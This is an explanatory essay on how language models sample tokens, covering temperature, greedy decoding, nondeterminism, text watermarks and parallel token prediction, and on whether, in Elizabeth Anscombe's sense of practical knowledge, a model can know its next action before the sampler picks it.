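# Token sampling and whether a language model can know its own next action

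## How a language model produces an action, and what knowing one's own action means

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it builds an answer from small pieces called tokens. At each step, a trained neural network calculates the probability of every possible next token, and a second, far simpler program picks one, usually at random. This is called token sampling.

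A person writing a word normally knows which word it is as she writes it. On the usual description, a language model's network finishes its computation before a token is sampled, and receives the chosen token only afterwards, as more text to process. This raises the question of whether a language model can know what it is doing as it does it, or can only find out later. The answer depends partly on how these systems work and partly on what it means to know one's own action, which philosophers have argued about since the 1950s.

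### The generation loop

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, most of them complete words. Each token has an identifying number, and the network receives only these numbers. Language models were for a long time unable to count the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as a token or two, not as a string of letters.

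The network takes in the whole text so far and runs it through a stack of layers. In each layer the representation of a token picks up information from the tokens that precede it. Out of the last layer comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which one can write as

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1}),$$

the probability of a token given everything before it. After "To be or not to", to borrow an example from Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the highest probability might go to "be". The complete list of probabilities is the output distribution. It is also all that the network delivers. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a paper on copyright that had to be exact about where a text comes from, defines the network as a function from token sequences to probability distributions, and points out that the next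 token itself is not among its outputs.

Turning the list into a token is the job of the sampler. *Heads or Tails* (2025) gives its form:

$$\text{Sample}: P(\mathbb{V}) \times [0,1] \to \mathbb{V}.$$

Here $\mathbb{V}$ is the vocabulary and $P(\mathbb{V})$ is the set of possible output distributions. The sampler takes one of these distributions and a random number $r$ between 0 and 1, and returns one token. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread thinly over thousands of other tokens. The sampler can lay these shares end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that "participants" covers 0 to 0.08, "women" covers 0.08 to 0.14, and "men" covers 0.14 to 0.19. It then returns "women" if $r$ is 0.10 and "men" if $r$ is 0.15, although the network has done exactly the same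 computation in both cases.

According to Barolo, most systems draw the next token at random, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened the probabilities. The sampler can instead always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Short accounts of language models, including Millière and Buckner's, often describe generation this way, but greedy decoding tends to produce dull, repetitive text.

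The chosen token then goes at the end of the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. The loop continues until the sampler picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. A reply of three hundred tokens takes about three hundred passes and as many draws. Each token depends on the prompt, all the earlier picks and the random number drawn at its own step. Early picks can strongly affect the rest of the reply. Once "women" is in the text, the network computes every later distribution for a sentence about women.

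Writers disagree about how much of this to call "the language model". *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) says that, strictly speaking, the model is only the architecture and its trained parameters, and everything else belongs to a larger system around it. *Heads or Tails* defines a language model as a probability distribution paired with a sampling function. The random number comes from outside the network on both definitions, but whether it comes from outside the *model* depends on the definition, so an argument about what a model can know should use the same one throughout. Here, "network" means only the trained part.

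Sampling usually plays a part in training too, but not in the first stage. In that stage the network processes an enormous amount of existing text, and a procedure adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nothing needs to be sampled, because the text already contains that token. Keshet (2026) writes in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that sampling plays no part in training at all, but that is true only of this first stage. In the reinforcement learning that usually follows, as Barolo describes it, the model generates answers, a scoring program rates them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Those answers are sampled, so text that the sampler helped produce also shapes the finished network.

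### From tokens to acts

A language model's action is usually the text it produces. If a user asks whether a mushroom is edible and the model outputs "No", it has given an answer, and sampling a single token may have determined which answer it gave. In a longer reply, the action is spread over many tokens, some of which could have been different without it mattering.

Tokens can also trigger other programs. Barolo's example is a user asking what the weather is like in Vienna today. The network has no access to current weather, but developers have trained it to respond to such questions with a tool call, a short structured text that names a function, `get_weather`, and a location, Vienna. The application that surrounds the model recognises the format, queries a weather service, and adds the result to the text. The network then continues the text, and the user gets a forecast. Anthropic, which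 makes the Claude models, writes in *How tool use works* that the model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange, in which the developer's code takes the actions that the model has suggested.

Whether a function looks up the weather or deletes a folder, it runs because of a string of tokens that the sampler picked one by one. One draw may decide whether the reply opens with a tool call or an ordinary sentence, and another may decide which city or folder the call names. Recent models also write out long reasoning before they answer or act. The same loop produces the tokens of that reasoning, so a plan in it is partly the result of earlier draws.

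Generating text by predicting tokens and sampling them at random does not rule out that a language model is an agent. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for one version of the inference that it does, in which people conclude that a model trained to minimise next-token prediction error only predicts tokens and cannot, for instance, reason. The training objective does not fully describe what the trained network learned to do, and later training pursues other objectives.

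Keshet reaches a sceptical conclusion by a different argument. On this view, randomness makes the output indeterminate but does not make the model its author. An author must have states that mean something to it, and must be able to take actions as its own and answer for them. Keshet holds that language models can do neither, and so are not morally responsible for what they produce. Whether or not that is right, one can still ask the narrower question of whether the system is in a position to know what it is doing as it outputs a token.

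### Anscombe on knowing what one is doing

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the modern form of the idea that acting on purpose involves a special kind of knowledge. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) sought to distinguish the things people do intentionally from everything else that is true of them. On her account, an act is intentional if the question "Why are you doing that?", meant as a request for a reason, applies to it. If the agent replies "I did not know I was doing that," the question does not apply, and the act was not intentional under that description.

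"For no particular reason" is still an answer to Anscombe's question "Why?". Holton's *Anscombe II* illustrates this with an example from Anscombe's own text, in which someone asks how much money is in my pocket and I answer "None". So for Anscombe, an arbitrary pick can be intentional, as idle doodling can, but an agent who doesn't know what they are doing is not doing it intentionally.

A teacher writing "The test is on Thursday" on a blackboard could shut her eyes and still say what she was writing, while a pupil at the back has to look at the board to find out. Anscombe described the teacher's kind of knowledge as "without observation", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action illustrates it with a similar example. The teacher may not know that the chalk is squeaking, even though writing the sentence and making the noise are the same movement of her arm. She knows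 this movement as writing the sentence but not as making the noise, and it is intentional only under the description she knows.

Anscombe's first illustration of knowledge without observation is the position of one's limbs. I can normally say whether my knee is bent without working it out from a sign such as a tingle; in her words, "nothing shews him the position of his limbs". Observation in her sense includes inference as well as perception, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains. Someone who infers that she must be writing "Thursday", because she always sets tests on Thursdays, does not have this kind of knowledge, even if she is right.

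A person can know about a movement without observing it even when the movement is not intentional. People know in this way about the jolt they sometimes feel as they fall asleep, but nobody has a reason for it. *Anscombe on 'Practical Knowledge'* (2010) warns that even the example of the limbs can mislead, because my awareness that my knee is bent plays no part in making it bent. The teacher, by contrast, would not have been intentionally writing anything if she had been moving the chalk in a daze, with no idea that letters were appearing. Anscombe calls knowledge like the teacher's "practical knowledge" and, borrowing a phrase from Aquinas, describes it as "the cause of what it understands", whereas ordinary knowledge derives from the things known. Campbell's *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge* interprets this to mean that what the agent takes herself to be doing helps to constitute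 what she is intentionally doing. "Cause" does not refer here to an earlier thought that makes the arm move.

The difference is clearest when something goes wrong. Suppose the teacher means to write "Thursday" but writes "Tuesday" out of habit. A pupil who had assumed she was writing "Thursday" corrects his belief, but she corrects the board, because her mistake was in what she did. Anscombe's example is a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him, writing down what goes into the basket. As Thompson (1998) summarises it in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, the detective fixes a mismatch by changing his list, and the shopper by changing the contents of the basket. The teacher still watches the board to keep her line straight and to catch slips. On Campbell's reading, seeing the board helps her make the writing match what she means to write, but it is not her evidence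 for what she means to write.

Anscombe draws a matching distinction for the future. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) illustrates it with the sentence "I am going to fail this exam." Asked why, one student says that he has failed every other exam in the course. This is evidence that he will fail, so his remark was what Anscombe calls an estimate of the future. Another student says that she wants to annoy her parents. This is a reason for failing, so her remark expressed an intention. The two remarks use the same words and would be made true by the same fact, but their justifications differ. On the face of it, an output distribution is material for an estimate, because it indicates how likely each token is to come next, as a student's past marks indicate how likely he is to fail.

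Anscombe claims that if an agent is doing something intentionally under some description, she knows that she is doing it under that description, and this knowledge does not rest on observation. *Action and Luminosity* (2018), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, quotes her as holding that without such knowledge, what happens is not the execution of an intention. Finding out by looking is not enough. Speaks imagines a patient in physical therapy who sees in a mirror that a machine is moving her arm in circles. She knows what her arm is doing, but only as a spectator, and the circling is not her intentional act.

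The fact that an application's code, and not the network, runs a tool call does not by itself settle whether the model knows its own action. Anscombe discusses a man who directs a project without seeing it, and she treats his knowledge of what is being done as practical knowledge, though she finds it puzzling what to say when his workers ignore his orders. Sampling creates a difficulty at an earlier stage, because when the model, like the man, gives an order, it is not clear that it knows what the order is.

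### The argument

The loop and Anscombe's claim can be combined into an argument that a language model never emits a particular token intentionally. This version is a reconstruction, credited to no single author, and it concerns cases in which more than one token was possible. What would defeat each premise is listed below it.

1. A draw outside the network fixes which token the system emits.
   *Defeated if* the network's own computation leaves the draw nothing to decide, or if the agent in question is the whole system, so that the sampler is part of it.

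2. Nothing in the network before the draw carries the draw's outcome.
   *Defeated if* the network could receive the random number, or predict it, before the sampler used it.

3. So the network learns the outcome only when the token returns as input.
   *Defeated if* news of the draw reached the network by some other path.

4. Learning it in that way is observation.
   *Defeated if* the network's access to its own tokens differs in kind from its access to text that someone else wrote, perhaps as a person's sense of her own limbs differs from the sight of another's.

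5. Acting intentionally requires knowing, without observation, what one is doing.
   *Defeated if* people sometimes do things intentionally without such knowledge, as several philosophers have argued against Anscombe.

If all five premises hold, emitting that token is not an intentional act of the model.

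## What the sampler does and what the network cannot foresee

Premises 1 and 2 of the argument concern the step in the generation loop between the end of the network's computation and the selection of a token. This step involves only a little arithmetic, but it sets an exact limit on how well anything inside the network could predict the token.

### One draw, step by step

The network's last layer produces a number for every token in the vocabulary. Engineers call these numbers logits; "scores" will do here. They can be positive or negative, and a higher score means a likelier token. The sampler divides each score $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ and turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

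$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the output distribution, and other temperatures reshape it. Only the differences between scores matter, since the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$. Halving the temperature squares that ratio, so the more likely token gains probability relative to the other.

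Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) contains the unfinished sentence "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "grey", "overcast" and "wet", and the network gave them scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Running total | Probability at T = 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 2 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
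| overcast | 1 | 0.245 | 0.910 | 0.117 | 0.984 |
| wet | 0 | 0.090 | 1.000 | 0.016 | 1.000 |

The sampler then draws its random number between 0 and 1, here called $u$, with every value equally likely. Draxler, Will and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models*, write the rule for using it as

$$\text{Pick}(u, p) = \min\{\, j : p_1 + \dots + p_j > u \,\}.$$

The sampler adds up the shares along the earlier line and stops at the first token whose running total exceeds $u$. If $u$ is 0.70, then at temperature 1 the sampler passes "grey", where the running total is 0.665, and stops at "overcast". At temperature 0.5, the same $u$ gives "grey".

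The order of the list is arbitrary. If "wet" came first and "grey" last, a $u$ of 0.70 would give "grey" at temperature 1 as well. Reordering the list doesn't change any token's chance of being picked, because that chance is the length of the token's stretch of the line, wherever the stretch lies. So a high $u$ does not mean an unusual word, and $u$ gives no information about the next token without the probabilities.

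Many samplers also remove less likely tokens before they draw. AWS's *Request and Response*, Amazon's documentation for older Claude models on its cloud service, describes the two usual methods. Top-k keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, adds tokens in order from the most likely down until their total probability reaches a chosen value, and drops the rest. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. With a top-k of 2 at temperature 1, "wet" drops out, "grey" rises to 0.731 and "overcast" to 0.269, and a $u$ of 0.70 now gives "grey". A top-p of 0.8 keeps the same two words at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 it keeps only "grey", whose probability alone is above 0.8, so the sampler always picks "grey".

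Draxler and colleagues point out that the text so far and $u$ together determine the token, so they could build models that receive $u$ as an input. An ordinary network receives only the text.

### The limit on foresight

Suppose that some process inside the network tries to guess the next token before the draw. It may use everything the network has, including the whole text and all the stored activations (the results that the network keeps from earlier tokens). It may even know the final probabilities exactly. It cannot use $u$, which never enters the network. If the process guesses token $g$, it is right whenever $u$ happens to fall in $g$'s stretch of the line, which has probability $p_g$. The best it can do is to guess the likeliest token every time, and then

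$$P(\text{guess is right}) = \max_i p_i.$$

In the example, always guessing the most probable token, "grey", is right 66.5% of the time at temperature 1. Varying the guess cannot improve on this, because a process that guesses token $i$ with probability $q_i$ is right with probability $\sum_i q_i p_i$, an average of the $p_i$ that cannot exceed the largest of them. If the process guessed each token as often as the sampler picks it, with "grey" 66.5% of the time and "overcast" 24.5% of the time, it would be right only 51% of the time.

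A bigger or better-trained network would have the same limit for any given odds. It could make its next token easier to predict by changing those odds to put more probability on one candidate.

The largest probability shows how good the best guess is. Entropy takes in the whole list and measures how much the draw adds to what the network already had:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Each term multiplies a token's surprise, $-\log p_i$, by its probability, so entropy is the average surprise. In the example at temperature 1, the surprise is 0.41 nats for "grey", 1.41 for "overcast" and 2.41 for "wet", and the entropy is 0.83. At temperature 0.5, the entropy falls to 0.44. For comparison, a fair coin flip has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and when one token is certain, the entropy is zero.

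The two measures constrain each other. No token is less surprising than the likeliest one, so the average surprise cannot be lower than that token's surprise. It follows that

$$\max_i p_i \geq e^{-H}.$$

When entropy is close to zero, then, a good guess is nearly always right.

All of this assumes that nothing the network can compute gives any information about $u$, which is a weaker condition than true randomness. Samplers commonly get $u$ from a pseudorandom generator, a program that calculates a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. Anyone with the seed could calculate every $u$ in advance, but the network isn't given the seed, so it can't predict the draws any better than if they were truly random.

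A text watermark changes how the sampler chooses between words. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would carry one, and in November it extended the watermark to several older models. Ordinarily, a random number determines whether the model writes "grey" or "overcast". With the watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the few preceding words, but still looks random to anyone without the key. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, the key and the recent tokens are used to score each candidate token, and the sampling favours those with good scores.

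The network already has the preceding words, so it needs only the key to make a better prediction. Someone with both the key and the output distribution could beat the limit above, perhaps by a wide margin. Premise 2 still holds with the watermark only because the network doesn't have the key.

### Temperature comes after the network's last step

The sampler divides the scores by $T$ only after the network has computed them, so no pass through the network can detect the temperature directly. If two copies of a model receive the same prompt, one at temperature 0.5 and the other at temperature 2, their first passes are identical, including the scores. Later passes differ only if the sampler has picked different tokens.

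The network therefore generally has the odds for temperature 1 with no cut, not the final odds. Dividing every score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the best guess is the same token at any temperature, but the temperature affects how often that guess is right. In the example, "grey" comes up 50.6% of the time at temperature 2, 66.5% at temperature 1 and 86.7% at temperature 0.5. A prediction made inside the network using the unscaled 66.5% would be too high at temperature 2 and too low at temperature 0.5.

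Temperature does leave an indirect trace in the text, which shows up in how surprising the tokens are under the network's unscaled probabilities. In the example, the average surprise is 0.83 nats per token at temperature 1, where the sampler uses those probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0.5 the sampler picks "grey" more often, and the average falls to 0.56. At temperature 2 it rises to 1.09. A single token reveals almost nothing about the temperature, since "grey" is a common result at all three, but the difference in total surprise grows over a long text.

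G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that a network's later predictions respond to the sampling temperature. They had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which had been through only the first stage of training, continue 20 pieces of web text at each of several temperatures. As the text grew, the entropy of the network's output distribution stayed roughly flat at temperature 1, fell at lower temperatures, and rose at a high temperature. The network was responding to the tokens sampled so far, which are some evidence of the temperature but not of the sampler's next random number, $u$.

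### When there is no draw

The softmax formula is undefined at $T = 0$ because it would divide by zero, but as $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. In the example, the odds of "grey" against "overcast" are already about 22,000 to 1 at temperature 0.1. Software therefore treats "temperature zero" as greedy decoding, where the sampler picks the most likely token instead of drawing one at random.

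Premise 1 fails under greedy decoding because it requires a draw outside the network to fix the token. Premise 2, taken literally, is about the outcome of a draw, so it no longer applies. But its point was that nothing in the network carries the identity of the token before the sampler picks it, and that is false here, because the finished scores already single out one token and the sampler only reads it off.

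It is less clear whether greedy decoding gives the network any knowledge it lacked. Greedy decoding is a sampler setting that the network cannot detect. Given the same prompt, its first pass is the same whether the sampler takes the top token or draws at temperature 1. If knowledge depends only on the network's internal state, and the network does not know that "grey" is coming at temperature 1, then it does not know under greedy decoding either, even though the sampler is then certain to choose its top token.

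One reply is that knowledge can depend on circumstances as well as on internal states, so perhaps a guess that is bound to be right counts as knowledge even if the guesser cannot tell that it is. A developer could also supply the missing fact by writing "you are running at temperature zero" in the prompt. Either way, the argument's claim that a draw fixes the token is false under greedy decoding. That alone does not show that a model knows its next token as the teacher at the blackboard knows her next word.

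### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Without a random draw, the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces the variation to how busy the server is. It argues that the usual explanation, that graphics chips do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong.

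The problem arises because computers round floating-point numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. A computer that adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$ returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it returns 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A chip that repeats the same calculation on the same data, however, normally adds in the same order every time. When Thinking Machines ran one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit.

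A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size varies with how many people are using the service at that moment. Fast software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding and shifts the scores very slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied for first place, this shift can reverse their order, so the same request can produce different text from that point on.

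To see how much this matters, Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, as far as the date of Feynman's birth. At the 103rd token they diverged, with 992 giving his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". The engineers then rewrote the relevant software so that it added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The repeatable software was slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, its fastest version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for standard software.

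These findings do not support premise 2. The rounding happens inside the network's computation, so the finished scores already reflect it, and the highest score still determines the token. Nobody could have told from the prompt alone whether a particular run would produce "Queens", but the network's scores had determined this by the end of the relevant pass. By contrast, ordinary sampling with a fixed seed gives the same text on every run if the computation is also repeatable, but a number from outside the network still determines whether the token is "grey" or "overcast". Repeatability therefore doesn't show whether the network has determined the output before the sampler acts, which is all that premise 2 concerns.

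### Who can still turn the draw off

Several leading developers no longer let people freely choose greedy decoding on their newer models, so it matters less to the argument. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, written for models released in November 2026, tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values cause errors. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* says that temperature must be 1.0 or unset, top-p must be unset or at least 0.99 and below 1.0, and the service does not support top-k. Anthropic had already blocked non-default values on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, some older models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, still accept them.

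OpenAI likewise restricts sampling settings for models that reason before answering. According to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a table of permitted settings for the GPT-5 series that developers compiled on OpenAI's forum, reasoning models generally allow no sampling parameters. GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature if the developer turns its reasoning off. The Chinese company Moonshot states in its documentation that users cannot change the temperature of Kimi K2.6.

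Google was more permissive, at least until the middle of 2026. TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a guide for users of a programming library, includes code that sends a temperature of 0.3 to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The guide also covers Ollama, a program that lets people run models on their own computers, where they control the sampler and can set the temperature to zero.

When the temperature is fixed at 1 and top-p is at least 0.99, the sampler uses very nearly the probabilities the network produced, unless the provider makes other adjustments. This removes the mismatch between the network's probabilities and those used to choose the token. It also prevents users from turning off random sampling, so for these models the argument must be judged on cases where the token is chosen at random.

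### How often the draw is in real doubt

Sometimes the sampler draws a token when there is almost no choice to make. In Anthropic's example, a sentence says that Isaac Newton's most famous work was called "Principia". Only "Mathematica" can follow, so the watermark has no alternative token to favor. The same is true of the token after "2 + 2 =" and of much computer code, where a different token would break the program.

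G. and Lindsey measured how common such tokens are in a study mainly about whether models recognise their own writing. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model from 2024, hold conversations on open-ended topics with a small model that played the user, and calculated the entropy of the output distribution for each token of the chat model's replies. The median was 0.02 nats and nearly all tokens were below 1 nat, so the worked example, at 0.83 nats, is close to the uncertain end of the range.

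The inequality above implies that at 0.02 nats, the most likely token had a probability of at least 98%. If only two tokens were possible, the split was about 99.7% to 0.3%. For at least half of the tokens in these replies, a predictor inside the network with access to the output distribution could have named the next token before the draw and almost never been wrong.

When the same model was given ordinary English web pages, without chat formatting, its median uncertainty was 1.74 nats, about the same as in a choice among five or six equally likely tokens. People wrote those pages, so the figure measures the network's uncertainty when predicting someone else's words, not when a sampler is choosing the text. The low figure for chat comes from one model, now well behind the best ones, on simple prompts. It may not carry over to long tasks in which a model's own words alternate with search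 results and files.

A network could be nearly sure of its next token at every step and still, more often than not, be wrong about the exact text of its reply. Suppose that at each of 300 steps the most likely token had a probability of 99.7%. The chance that the sampler would pick the most likely token every time is $0.997^{300}$, or about 41%. The entropies of the 300 tokens would add up to about 6 nats, which is the uncertainty of a choice among some 400 equally likely replies. The true total is probably higher, because the median does not reflect how uncertain the less certain half of the tokens were.

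## Models that receive the random number before the token is chosen

Premise 2 of the argument is that nothing in the network before the draw contains the draw's outcome. This is true of ordinary language models because the sampler uses its random number $u$ only after the network has finished. But $u$ does not depend on the text, so a program could draw it earlier and give it to the network as an input. Draxler and colleagues built models that work this way in December 2025 to generate text faster.

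### Parallel Token Prediction

An ordinary network needs a separate pass for every token because it cannot compute the odds for one token until it has received the previous one. Parallel Token Prediction removes this limit by drawing a random number for each of the next several tokens and adding these numbers to the input after the text. A small extra layer converts the 32 binary digits of each number into a vector, which is also how the network receives tokens.

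In the example "The weather today was cold and", "grey" covered the line from 0 to 0.665 and "overcast" covered it from 0.665 to 0.910. Suppose a full stop follows "grey" with probability 0.8 and "overcast" with probability 0.6, and otherwise the next word is "with". If the two random numbers are 0.70 and 0.75, the text continues "overcast with". After "grey", 0.75 would have given a full stop. So the network has to compute from the 0.70 that its next word is "overcast" before it can use the 0.75, and it does this within one pass, without receiving "overcast" as a token.

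Draxler and colleagues prove that this is always possible in principle. Write $t_{<i}$ for the existing text, $t_k$ for some later token and $P$ for the ordinary model's probabilities. Their first theorem is

$$t_k = f_P(t_{<i};\, u_i, \dots, u_k) \quad \text{for all } k \geq i.$$

The existing text and the random numbers up to position $k$ together determine token $k$. The proof goes one token at a time. The text determines the probabilities for token $i$, and comparing $u_i$ with their running totals gives the token. We then add that token to the text and repeat the step with $u_{i+1}$ for the next position.

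Their second theorem leaves out the last random number:

$$P(t_k \mid t_{<i},\, u_{i:k-1}) = P(t_k \mid t_{<k}).$$

Here $u_{i:k-1}$ stands for the random numbers from position $i$ to $k-1$. The right side is the ordinary output distribution, computed from every earlier token. The left side uses only the original text and the earlier random numbers. The two sides are equal because those numbers determine the missing tokens, so a network can use each number in place of its token.

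Each theorem has a corresponding model. The one-hot version receives $u_k$ when it predicts token $k$, and a perfect one would assign a probability of 1 to a single token. Premise 2 is false for this network, and the limit on foresight from the previous section no longer applies, because the network can now use $u$. However, the output no longer shows how likely the alternatives were, which developers need to know to change the temperature or measure uncertainty.

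The categorical version receives the earlier random numbers but not $u_k$, so it outputs the ordinary distribution, with "grey" at 66.5%, and a sampler then uses $u_k$ to choose the token. Premise 2 still holds for this version, but premise 3 fails because the network can compute the results of earlier draws from the random numbers before it receives any of those tokens as input.

### Recovering random numbers from text

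Training such a network requires texts paired with the random numbers that produced them, and ordinary text comes without those numbers. Draxler and colleagues therefore work backwards from the text to get them. An ordinary model, the teacher, computes the probability of each possible token at every position. The token that appears there covers a stretch of the line, and any number in that stretch would have produced it, so the training program picks one at random. For "overcast" it would pick a number between 0.665 and 0.910. The new network, the student, then learns to predict the rest of the text from its opening and these numbers.

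A test on computer code indicates that a trained student uses the random numbers to work out its own earlier tokens. In Python, "import" should be followed by a package name and "def" should be followed by the name of a new function. A model that predicted two tokens at once without the random numbers produced mismatched pairs about 60% of the time, because its second prediction could not depend on which first token was sampled. The one-hot student produced mismatched pairs less than 1% of the time.

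For general text, Draxler and colleagues adapted Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023, and used the original model to check the student's proposals. At each position, the original computes the token it would have picked with the same random number. The system keeps the student's tokens up to the first mismatch and uses the original's token there, so the final text is exactly what the original would have written. Across six kinds of task, this was 2.4 times as fast as ordinary generation.

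The paper also reports 4.2 accepted tokens per step, but in that setup the two models take turns, and the count includes one token per step supplied by the original model. When drafting and checking ran at the same time, which seems to be how the team measured the speedup, the system accepted 2.9 tokens per step. In both setups, the student predicted about three tokens correctly before its first error. Acceptance rose to 6.1 tokens per step when the student checked its own proposals instead. For this check, it computed its ordinary probabilities without the random numbers in its input, then applied the same random numbers to them. The student was therefore better at predicting its own token-by-token choices than the original model's.

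### Variational decoding

The students in these text experiments all imitated an existing model. Draxler and colleagues also trained a categorical model without a teacher, on sequences of taxi pick-up locations in New York, and it predicted them almost exactly as well as an ordinary model did. But training was slow because the program had to recover the random numbers one position at a time.

In October 2026, Draxler, Geyer and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding*, got round this by training one network to work in two modes. In the encoder mode, it reads text and computes the odds for each next token in the ordinary way. The training program uses those odds to give each token a random input that could have produced it. In the decoder mode, the network receives these inputs and has to rebuild the text, up to 16 tokens at once. Training minimises the total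 surprise in both modes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i -\log q(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \; + \; \sum_i -\log p(x_i \mid u_{\leq i}).$$

The first sum is the usual training loss for a language model, and the second measures how badly the decoder reconstructs each token $x_i$ from the random inputs, including the input for that token. Variational methods replace a quantity that is too hard to compute with a bound on it. Computing the probability that the decoder produces a given text would require summing over every combination of random inputs that could lead to it, so $\mathcal{L}$ gives an upper bound on the text's surprise instead.

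The random inputs are now 512 fixed directions in the space where the network represents tokens, instead of points on a line. Each token gets a share of these directions that matches its probability, chosen from those that point in roughly the same direction as the token's representation.

The team trained models with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. After further training, the 1.3-billion-parameter versions did about as well on tests of mathematics, coding and following instructions as an ordinary model with the same training, and answered 2.3 to 5.7 times as fast. The encoder and decoder modes share all their parameters except those that convert inputs into vectors, so premise 2 is true of this network only when it runs as an encoder.

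### Choices computed from a secret key

Some samplers, such as the one behind Anthropic's watermark, use a secret key and the preceding words in place of a random number. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed such a scheme in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in 2022, while he was on leave at OpenAI. He described it as a wrapper placed over the neural net.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, set out the rule. A function takes the key and the last few tokens and gives every token $i$ in the vocabulary a random-looking value $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The sampler then picks the token with the highest

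$$r_i^{1/p_i}.$$

If $r$ were 0.5 for "grey", 0.9 for "overcast" and 0.6 for "wet", the results would be 0.35, 0.65 and 0.003, and the sampler would pick "overcast". Across many different contexts, each token is still chosen as often as its probability $p_i$ requires, because the chosen token is also the one with the smallest $-\ln r_i / p_i$. If $r_i$ is uniformly random, this quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate $p_i$, and the chance that token $i$'s event comes first is $p_i$. Aaronson stresses in *Theory and AI Alignment*, the written version of a talk from October 2025, that the scheme leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only how the system uses them.

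OpenAI never deployed the scheme, but according to Aaronson, Google DeepMind put something very similar into Gemini. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes that system, SynthID-Text. It draws a set of candidate tokens at random from the output distribution, then runs a knockout tournament between them. The winner of each match depends on the key and, in the paper's experiments, the last four tokens. Because the candidates are drawn at random, even someone who had the key and knew the output distribution could not always predict the final winner.

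Under Aaronson's rule, by contrast, the network lacks only the key, which stays the same from one token to the next. A network might therefore learn the key's effects from examples, which is impossible with fresh random numbers. Gu and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 7B. In one method, they trained a copy of the model to match the keyed sampler's choices, and in another they trained it on 640,000 watermarked passages. They then generated text with an ordinary sampler and looked for the watermark.

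The results depended on how many preceding tokens went into the function. With two, the watermark was easy to detect, and the odds of ordinary text showing so strong a pattern by chance were typically below one in a hundred billion. The pattern persisted at temperature zero, so it must have been in the network's own scores. However, it was far weaker than the keyed sampler's own pattern, and it disappeared after further training on ordinary text. With four preceding tokens, the trained models' text was hard to tell from unmarked text. These networks had learned which tokens the key tended to favour, but could not reliably work out each choice.

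A network can also learn such a pattern without anyone intending it. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that models trained on another model's watermarked reasoning inherited a detectable bias under all three watermarks it tested, including Aaronson's and SynthID. If a developer trained a model on its own watermarked output and kept the same key, the model might learn to predict its sampler's choices slightly better than the token probabilities alone allow. But a bias that shows up over thousands of tokens may be of little use for predicting any one of them.

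### Reasoning in vectors instead of tokens

Researchers have also built models that reason for a while without producing tokens. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes one. A language model normally uses the vector from its last layer to compute scores for the next token. This model instead takes that vector as its next input. After a set number of these steps, it returns to ordinary tokens for its answer.

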